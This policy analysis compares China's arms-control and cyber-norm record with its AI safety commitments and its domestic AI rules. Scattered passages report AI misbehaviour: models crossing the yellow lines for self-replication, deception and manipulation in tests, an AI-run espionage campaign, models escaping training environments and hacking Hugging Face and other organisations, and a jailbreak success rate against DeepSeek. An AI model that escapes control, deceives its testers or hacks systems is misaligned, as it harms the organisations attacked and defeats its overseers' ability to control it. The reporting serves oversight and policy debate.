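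Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this, but no public evidence links a company's report of a particular flaw to a government break-in. The rule cannot explain the Exchange intrusions, which came several months before it took effect. The evidence that China's spies can see the reports is strong, but the evidence that they exploit them is only circumstantial. If they do, China is using a reporting system to create the threats that the norm is supposed to reduce.

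Other governments collect information about flaws too. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. China's rule covers all flaws, not only those already being exploited, so its officials see far more that would be useful to a hacker. The United States has no general requirement for companies to report flaws to the government. Its agencies find or buy their own, and officials from several departments decide which to disclose and which to keep secret. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft's Windows secret for years. After someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017, North Korean hackers used the tool in an attack that spread worldwide and disrupted British hospitals.

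### China's accusations and the American record

China usually responds to hacking accusations by saying that it "firmly opposes and combats cyber attacks and cyber theft in all forms", a statement Pakistan Today quoted in its coverage of Salt Typhoon. Chinese officials called the Salt Typhoon allegations disinformation. In 2024, a Chinese government cyber agency published three reports on Volt Typhoon that described the group first as ordinary criminals and later as an invention of American intelligence. If American intelligence had invented the group, the other four countries in the alliance, Microsoft and several competing security companies would all have to have been fooled or be lying.

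China also accuses the United States of hacking. In 2022 it blamed the NSA for breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking systems for the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had for years had access to systems at the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks depend on accurate time, so this accusation resembles the American one about Volt Typhoon.

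The Chinese reports often describe the alleged tools in detail but include little that outsiders can verify, a weakness some American accusations share. At least some of China's accusations are probably true, since spying on a military university is the sort of thing the NSA exists to do, and Edward Snowden's documents showed that it had broken into the Chinese company Huawei. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a Chinese state media article, extended the complaint to AI, citing an expert who accused the United States of weaponising it against other countries.

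The United States has also prepared to attack infrastructure. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American forces had placed potentially disruptive software in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Trump denied the story, but if it was true, the operation was very similar to Volt Typhoon. In 2018 the Pentagon had adopted a strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity "at its source", meaning in foreign networks. Segal notes that John Bolton, who served as Trump's national security adviser, suggested that this included Chinese hackers.

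The American record of actual damage is worse than anything publicly known about China. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have written Stuxnet, the program that destroyed about a thousand machines at an Iranian nuclear plant before its discovery in 2010. The norms did not exist yet. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president in Caracas, and Trump suggested that American expertise had put out the city's lights. If hackers caused the blackout, they came closer to breaking the infrastructure norm than the Chinese groups in these four cases. Washington could argue that the military operation was lawful, though many governments disputed this. Whether the hackers broke the norm would then depend on its condition about international law.

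The comparison favours the United States in other respects. There is no good public evidence that its agencies steal trade secrets to help American companies, and it has been more open about how it plans to use its cyber forces. Segal recounts that in 2014 the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive operations, to convince them that the United States was showing restraint. The PLA did not reciprocate. A US-Chinese expert group meant to discuss such norms met once, in May 2016.

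The accusation that China ignores the UN norms is therefore weaker than the accusation of commercial theft. None of the four cases clearly breaks a norm as written, and the United States has carried out operations similar to at least two of them. The better criticism is that China has proposed stricter rules than the norms, which would ban stealing data from infrastructure and any intrusion on sovereignty, yet its hackers appear to act as if those rules applied only to other countries.

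## What China has promised on AI safety and what it has done

China began making international promises about AI safety in October 2023, more than five years after it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons. It has since made or joined six main sets of commitments. None is a treaty, and in most of them China accepts a principle without saying how it will uphold it.

### Two declarations in 2023

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road construction programme. The Foreign Ministry published the short text, which is addressed to every country. Its central statement on safety is that developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China also proposed testing AI systems according to how risky they are, and urged countries, especially large ones, to be prudent with military AI.

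The initiative does not define human control, so a company could claim to control a model because it can switch off the servers, even if nobody there could predict what the model would do. Other passages, which oppose exclusive groups and technological barriers, are aimed at American policy. The United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China the day before the initiative came out.

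Two weeks later China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or by design. They agreed to study these risks together and to develop domestic policies based on them. They also said that the companies building the models had a particular responsibility for safety. The declaration set no deadlines, so a government that has done nothing so far can still say it is developing its policies.

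The next day, a smaller group of mostly Western governments agreed to work on testing models before release. China was not among them, perhaps more because it was not invited than because it was reluctant. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe.

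### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

On 16 November 2024 Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's summary of the meeting included the point about nuclear weapons.

This is the clearest limit in any of China's AI promises, because a system that launched nuclear missiles by itself would plainly violate it. But it is narrow, since AI could still watch for incoming missiles, estimate their number and recommend a response, leaving a leader a few minutes to accept or reject the advice. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The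 difference matters especially for China, which the Pentagon believes is building the ability to fire back before enemy warheads land. Such a force depends on fast and accurate warning.

American officials had spent months urging China and Russia to match the three Western powers' commitment to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, so Beijing was agreeing to a rule that others had written. It probably gave up little, since the Communist Party wants the final say over its army and has no obvious wish to let a machine make the nuclear decision. The statement was a pledge between two leaders, and Biden left office nine weeks later. His government and Xi's held only one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

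### The action plan and the proposed organisation, 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan for American dominance in AI. Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points concern computing power, data, energy use and help for poorer countries. The point on safety proposes risk assessments, shared information about threats, emergency responses and research into making models easier to understand. It describes what countries should do together but assigns none of the work to China.

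Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Li said the organisation would help countries cooperate and share the benefits of AI, but he did not propose that it inspect laboratories or investigate accidents. Without such powers it might still be useful, for instance as a place for developing countries to learn about testing, but joining it would not oblige China to show anyone its models.

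### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the results an AI Dialogue, in which the two governments will discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the "next exchange" planned for November. The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

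The word "next" probably refers to talks a few days earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI during their consultations.

The American version appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passages quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) match the Chinese list almost exactly, except that they say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports, but China's list kept the old one. This need not be a disagreement about substance, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes the technology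 sound fake. Many researchers use superintelligence to mean AI far beyond human ability, and a channel limited to that would have nothing to do yet.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November, before he left for China. He said it would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' article of the same title (2026) quotes him as expecting exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models "before their release", and adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. China's list mentions only an exchange of views, not the exchanges on testing that Bessent expected.

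Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained what counts as an incident. If a Chinese laboratory found that one of its models had copied itself to an outside server during a test, American officials would want to hear about it within hours. But the laboratory might see it as a research result, and Beijing might treat it as an embarrassment or a secret. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

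Agreeing to set up a channel does not oblige a country to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. An AI channel would be most valuable in a crisis like that, when one side may not want to talk.

In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. But the dialogue had a date, so outsiders could follow up, which is unusual for a Chinese promise on AI. It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue met separately in November and whether anyone can yet send a message through the channel.

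### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, and he ranked it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three descriptions he gave of it:

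- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Bessent seems to have treated these as one agreement, but they differ in scope. The first covers every military decision a machine makes, however small. The second covers only major actions, though perhaps from beginning to end. The third covers only the launch of major operations, so a machine could choose the targets afterward.

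The Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a phrase from the 2023 initiative. It does not report that Trump agreed, and it does not mention military AI. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report includes the same sentence from Xi and does not mention military decisions either. It also reports that Trump mentioned superintelligence, alongside farm products and energy, as a field in which the two countries should cooperate more.

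What the two countries jointly agreed, according to Xinhua, was to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

China may have left out the military understanding because it never agreed to one in the form Bessent described. Xi could have repeated his usual line about human control, Trump could have replied that the military needed it too, and Bessent could have taken this as an agreement. Bessent also had a reason to present the exchange as a success, because Trump's party had just lost control of Congress and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the trip had produced few tangible victories.

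The leaders may also have agreed, and Chinese officials may have seen no need to publish the agreement. Human control of AI in general includes human control of military AI, and China had already written in its 2025 white paper that all relevant weapons systems must remain under human control. Chinese summaries of summits are selective, and Beijing has not denied Bessent's account.

The omission still matters somewhat, because when Xi agreed to a specific limit on military AI in 2024, the nuclear clause, Chinese officials included it in their published summary. The evidence shows at most that both leaders spoke in favour of human control and that the American side understood this to include military decisions. Trump's description was less specific than Bessent's. According to Reuters, he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

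Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global AI regulation on the day of the meeting. He could consistently oppose it and still want an understanding with China, but his opposition makes it less likely that he had a detailed set of limits in mind.

### What "major military actions" might cover

Nuclear strikes, invasions and large missile attacks are all major military actions by any definition. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding therefore covers the subject of the 2024 statement and also applies to conventional war.

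Smaller attacks are harder to classify. A single drone diving at a radar would be a minor event during a war, but could start one if it happened in the Taiwan Strait in peacetime. Officials would have to decide whether "major" refers to the size of an attack or to its possible consequences. Defining it by consequences would be much more useful for preventing an accidental conflict, but harder to program into a weapon.

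The broadest of Bessent's three descriptions cannot be meant literally unless "involved" means very little, because neither the Chinese nor the American navy is likely to give up its automatic anti-missile guns. Their officers could say that a person is involved because a person switched the gun on. By that standard, a commander who sends out a drone swarm to find its own targets is also involved, and even the swarm that CETC advertises as needing no signal would comply as long as an officer had ordered the mission.

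Hacking raises a further difficulty. An AI system that shut down a power grid could do as much harm as an air raid, but China's civilian intelligence agencies run many of the country's hackers and might not regard hacking as military action.

The narrow reading would change almost nothing for either military. PLA writers already insist that commanders should have the final say, and American officers do not propose to let software start wars. A statement of what both already intend can reassure each side a little about the other, and a written one would reassure them more.

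No joint text on military AI has appeared. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The three-way declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin on the same day does not explain it either. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes the declaration as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, immunity from international courts and a vow against nuclear war. In 2015, by contrast, Washington and Beijing each published the pledge on commercial cyber theft in the same English words.

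The planned action plan on strategic stability could include a clause on military AI. Trump and Xi could also publish one at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet in mid-December.

### The promises side by side

The table covers the same four questions for these promises as for the older ones on weapons and hacking. A principle states an aim, while a procedure requires the parties to do something, such as meet.

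| Promise | Kind | What do the words forbid? | Whom do they bind? | Could anyone see a breach? | What has China done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Principle | Loss of human control, which it leaves undefined | China politically, as the author | Hardly | Issued binding rules on AI services and voluntary guidance on severe risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Principle | Nothing specific | 28 countries and the EU, politically | Hardly | Took part in later summits but did not join the Seoul ministers' statement |
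| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Principle with one clear limit | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, with uncertain force since Biden left office | Only through a leak or a disaster | No known breach |
| Action plan and proposed organisation, 2025 | Principles and a proposal | Nothing | China politically, as the proposer | Only if China dropped the organisation | Continued to promote the organisation |
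| AI Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Procedure | Nothing, but both sides must meet and open a channel | Both governments, politically | Yes for a missed meeting, less easily for an unused channel | Meeting and working channel both unconfirmed |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Principle, by the American account | At least the launch of major operations by AI alone | Trump and Xi, if both accept that account | Hardly | Left it out of both published summaries |

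China's clearest prohibition concerns nuclear command, one of the most secret activities of any government, so outsiders would struggle to check whether China is keeping that promise. The promises they can check only commit China to talks. Outsiders will notice if the AI Dialogue stops meeting, but they will learn little from that about how carefully Chinese companies test their models. China's behaviour at home is better evidence of that.

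### Binding rules on AI services

China regulated chatbots earlier than most countries. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

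A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies have to test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. Companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Their model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document came into force in November 2025.

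These are real obligations, and the government can keep a product off the market. Companies that go through the process also gain staff and habits that would be useful for other kinds of testing. But the tests mostly cover what a chatbot says to the public. A model could pass them and still be good at planning a cyberattack on its own, or behave differently when it detects a test.

The rules also apply to a company or institute only once it offers a model to the public in China. A developer that uses a model only inside its laboratory, perhaps to speed up its own AI research, would not need to register it, although a dangerous loss of control could begin there.

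Later rules have also dealt with particular harms. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules that would require providers of AI companions to watch for emotional dependence and step in when a user talks about suicide. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision for AI and leaves the details to later rules.

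China has moved more slowly towards a general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024. The council's 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

A channel for AI incidents also requires that somebody in Beijing hears about them. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly, within an hour for critical infrastructure. That would cover many attacks that use AI, but it is less clear that a laboratory would have to report a model that deceived its testers or tried to escape if no network or data was harmed.

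### National plans for the worst risks

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A national emergency plan published two months earlier had included AI among the risks for the authorities to watch.

The most detailed official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and China's cyber emergency centre released in September 2025. It covers the risks that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that it could escape human control. One of its principles is preventing loss of control. It recommends that people remain able to intervene in and halt systems in extreme situations, and it proposes grading risks by severity.

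The framework is voluntary, and it sets no test result that would require a developer to stop training a model or withhold it from the public. It is useful because it makes loss of control an official concern, which gives researchers and regulators a basis for further work. Chinese standards also tend to become more formal over time, as when the technical document on chatbots became a national standard within about fifteen months.

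In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. The association is a network of existing bodies and has no known power to demand access to a company's model. It could still be the natural partner for the exchange on testing that Bessent described.

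### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The best Chinese work on severe risks goes well beyond what the law requires. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross.

The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered hacking, biology and chemistry, manipulation, deception, self-replication, automated AI research and collusion between AI systems.

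No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it in biology and chemistry. The state-backed laboratory was candid in reporting these results, which included Chinese models.

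The tests are now well over a year old, and their reassuring findings on hacking look outdated. In September 2025, two months after the findings were published, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, which it said an AI model had mostly carried out. The laboratory's red lines are also not binding on any company. A developer that learned its model had crossed one could decide for itself how to respond and would not have to tell anyone.

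The US federal system is not clearly better than China's. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, which ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models share their test results with the government. California filled part of the gap that September with a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. China then had stricter national rules on what chatbots could say, but the California law dealt more directly with catastrophic risk.

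### What Chinese companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. The companies promised to create safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and systems, be more open about what their models can do, and support research into the safety of advanced AI.

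Zhipu AI, now also known as Z.ai, had signed stricter commitments in Seoul that May, alongside American and European companies. The signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their plans for doing this by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese. Zhipu had missed a deadline it had accepted. The company, not the Chinese government, had made the promise, and the penalty for missing the deadline was bad publicity.

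In a September 2025 *Nature* article on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported safety tests and acknowledged that techniques called jailbreaks can get around the model's refusals. That month, a US government testing centre found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. The centre is not neutral, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls against China. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so independent researchers could repeat such tests.

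Publishing a model helps human control by letting outsiders inspect it, which makes it harder for the developer to hide the model's faults. But it also weakens control, because the developer can never recall the model and anyone with enough computing power can remove its safeguards. If American officials used the new channel to warn Beijing about a dangerous model that people had already downloaded, neither government could withdraw it.

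The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D-minus. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI led with a C-plus. The two leaders were therefore about as far ahead of the worst American companies as they were of the Chinese ones. The grades are a fair measure of transparency but a poor measure of safety, because they depend heavily on what companies publish and a firm that tests carefully in private does badly.

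### The export controls drafted in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have an easier licensing process. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

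The controls could help with safety, because officials would learn which powerful systems were leaving the country and could stop a dangerous one. But a licence would depend on where a model goes, and the draft does not require tests of what the model can do before a company uses it in China. A foreigner could also misuse a model as easily through an app as through a copy on a server abroad. The design makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology from competitors, which is how Washington uses many of its controls.

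The draft is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 initiative, in which China objected to countries putting up barriers to AI. The commerce ministry responds that most AI technology will remain free to export. American restrictions are broader and older, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit Washington tightened them again to limit China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China has not broken a promise by responding with restrictions of its own. But its draft licensing system for advanced AI would require companies to apply before sending a model abroad, and China does not yet require anything similar before a laboratory trains one.

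## Whether the weapons and cyber records predict conduct on AI safety

Most of China's promises on AI are too vague or too recent to judge whether it has kept them, so outsiders fall back on its record on autonomous weapons and cyber norms. How well that record predicts its conduct on AI safety depends on how similar the situations are, since a government that breaks rules to gain an advantage over others may still guard against dangers to itself.

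### Five features compared

| | Autonomous weapons | Commercial theft | Infrastructure intrusion | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would a state gain by breaking the promise? | Weapons that react faster and resist jamming | Designs and secrets for its companies | Leverage in a future war | Time saved, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly enemy soldiers and nearby civilians | Foreign companies | Foreign civilians and armed forces | Possibly everyone, including the developer's own country |
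| Can others see a breach? | Hardly, because autonomy depends on software | Often, but late | Sometimes, after years | They can see large data centres but not skipped tests |
| Who controls the definitions? | All parties by consensus, so each can hold out for its own | Both governments agreed on the words, but each judges its own intent | Each state decides what counts as critical | Nobody yet, so developers mostly set their own limits |
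| Which Chinese bodies act? | The PLA and state arms makers | The PLA, then increasingly the Ministry of State Security and contractors | State-backed hackers, according to the United States and its allies | Companies and laboratories, under civilian regulators |

AI safety resembles autonomous weapons and cyber operations in that a country could make similar gains by cheating, and some kinds of cheating are hard to detect. It differs most in who gets hurt and who does the work. Military and intelligence hackers work in secret for the state, whereas Chinese AI developers are mostly companies with customers, competitors and a regulator that can keep their chatbots off the market. The hackers' conduct is therefore weak evidence of how carefully DeepSeek tests its models.

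The diplomats who handle weapons and AI overlap much more. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. The drafting habits in the Geneva papers, such as proposing a ban that applies only when five conditions hold at once, could easily carry over to AI. The weapons record is therefore a better guide to how China will word an AI agreement than to how its laboratories will behave.

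China's choice of delegates also matters. Segal told a congressional advisory commission that the PLA's delegates to earlier cyber dialogues came from its foreign affairs office, not its hacking units. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts, and cite the stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva.

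### Why restraint could serve China

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, bases its case for talks on the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. An AI system that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule, so the United States would not have to trust China's good intentions.

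In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself, according to *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from the German Marshall Fund. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the limits of their safety tests. The Kimi K3 incident probably matters most to Beijing, because it shows that Chinese laboratories can face the same problem.

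In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's security centre, sees some convergence. Xiao points out that Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July speech in Shanghai to AI safety. An open-source model from China's Z.ai also reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, so each country may sometimes need the other's technology in an emergency.

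The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing fears American AI labs more than its own, which it thinks it has under control. If so, the shared danger gives China a strong reason to want American restraint and a weaker reason to slow down its own companies. China has a similar interest in a weapons ban that would restrain the United States.

### How a race changes the incentives

American officials take the same view of China. Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much in their competition that it is very hard for them to act together.

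Two countries can fear the same disaster and still take the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if only one country skips safety tests, it gains a lead worth 1.5 points and its rival loses 1.5. Each country that skips the tests also adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 100 points, so each decision to skip gives both countries an expected loss of 1 point.

- If both test, each gets 0.
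- If only one skips, it gets 0.5 and the other gets −2.5.
- If both skip, neither gains a lead and each gets −2.

Whatever the other country does, a country is half a point better off skipping tests. Both therefore skip them, and both do worse than if both had tested. The same temptation makes arms races hard to stop. A state may refuse to restrain itself if it can't trust the others to do the same, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats checks on compliance as potentially crucial.

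The result changes if the chance of disaster is 2%. Skipping alone then adds 2 points of expected harm for a gain of 1.5, so the country would test even if it expected its rival to cheat. The shared-danger argument therefore holds only when leaders think the danger is large and near enough to outweigh the advantage. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a government that wants to race has a motive to believe low estimates of the danger.

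The competition has also revived an old dispute over copying technology. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of "distilling" American models, or training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. China's commerce ministry called proposals to punish Chinese companies a double standard. Whether or not the accusations are true, copying models would offer much the same reward as stealing designs did for hackers.

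The comparison with hacking is limited, though, because a reckless AI developer may be the first victim of its own system. The cyber record is more relevant to risks that China might think it can push onto others, such as criminals abroad misusing a Chinese model.

### Nuclear tests, chemical weapons and missiles

China's moratorium on nuclear tests applies to its most important weapons. China conducted its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the test ban treaty that September, but like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so Chinese designers arguably had more to learn from further tests. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors would detect any sizeable explosion, and a Chinese test would have given the United States an excuse to resume its own.

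The network is less reliable at detecting very small explosions, and the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a small test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the network could not confirm the accusation from its data. Even if the accusation is true, China has gone thirty years without the large tests that others could easily detect.

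Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their relevant factories and stocks, and inspectors visit them, take samples and compare records, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. A member that suspects another can also demand a surprise visit, called a challenge inspection, but none has ever done so. China has accepted hundreds of routine inspections. In its compliance reports, the United States has still raised concerns about Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could serve as weapons. Visits to ordinary chemical plants would not settle those concerns.

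China also benefits from the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) complained that Japan had missed its deadlines four times. He also called a verification mechanism "the most effective means for ensuring compliance" with the separate treaty on biological weapons. The United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for that treaty in 2001. American negotiators could reasonably quote him to China in talks on AI.

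China's missile export record is less reassuring, but more useful to anyone drafting an agreement. In 1992 China promised in writing to observe the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting countries it had not joined, and the United States lifted sanctions in return. The strictest limits applied to missiles that could carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China argued that its M-11 missile was exempt because it flew about 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead, although it would have flown further with a lighter one.

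The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993 over M-11 technology sent to Pakistan. It lifted them in October 1994, when China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the limit, which closed the loophole about heavy warheads. The promise still did not cover parts or advice. In November 2000 China also promised not to help any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published export controls. Some trade continued, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Li Fangwei, over sales that included supplies for Iran's missile programme.

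### Checks, penalties or the subject of the promise?

China's conduct on missile exports and commercial theft changed over time, so the subject of a promise alone does not decide whether China keeps it. Conduct in both areas improved when Washington had a specific penalty ready and would drop it in return for better behaviour. China's restraint lasted much longer on nuclear tests, where others could detect a large breach, than on hacking.

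Outside checks may be a sign of China's willingness to comply as much as a cause of its compliance. Governments accept inspections most readily where they have little to hide or little to lose, and by the 1990s chemical weapons had little value to a country with nuclear ones. The test ban suggests that checks do matter somewhat, because nuclear weapons were valuable to China and it still stopped the tests that others could detect.

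Verification and penalties seem to explain changes in China's conduct within a field better than the subject matter does, while China's interests explain which checks it will accept. A handful of cases is too few to separate these two explanations cleanly. Little in the cases is also specific to China. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

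Most of China's promises on AI come with no inspections and no penalties for breaking them. In that respect they are closer to the UN cyber norms than to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### What American and Chinese analysts conclude

Few analysts expect an AI treaty soon. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September arrangements contain no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, in which rivals shared more information about their activities to avoid starting a war by mistake. By that standard, a dialogue can be worthwhile even if neither country makes concessions.

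Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two share testing methods. He doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks they can tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That seems right, although the people who understand a risk may not be the ones who decide what to do about it.

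Xiao wants similar things, including common expectations for pre-release model testing, incident reporting and a joint technical group. She suggests starting with emergency contact points between agencies. She admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before the talks.

The American writers Goldstein and Salib (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. The 2015 hacking pledge partly supports both views, since the threat of sanctions helped to produce it but lost its force once Washington was penalising China anyway. A threat works best if it is tied to one promise and withdrawn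 when China complies.

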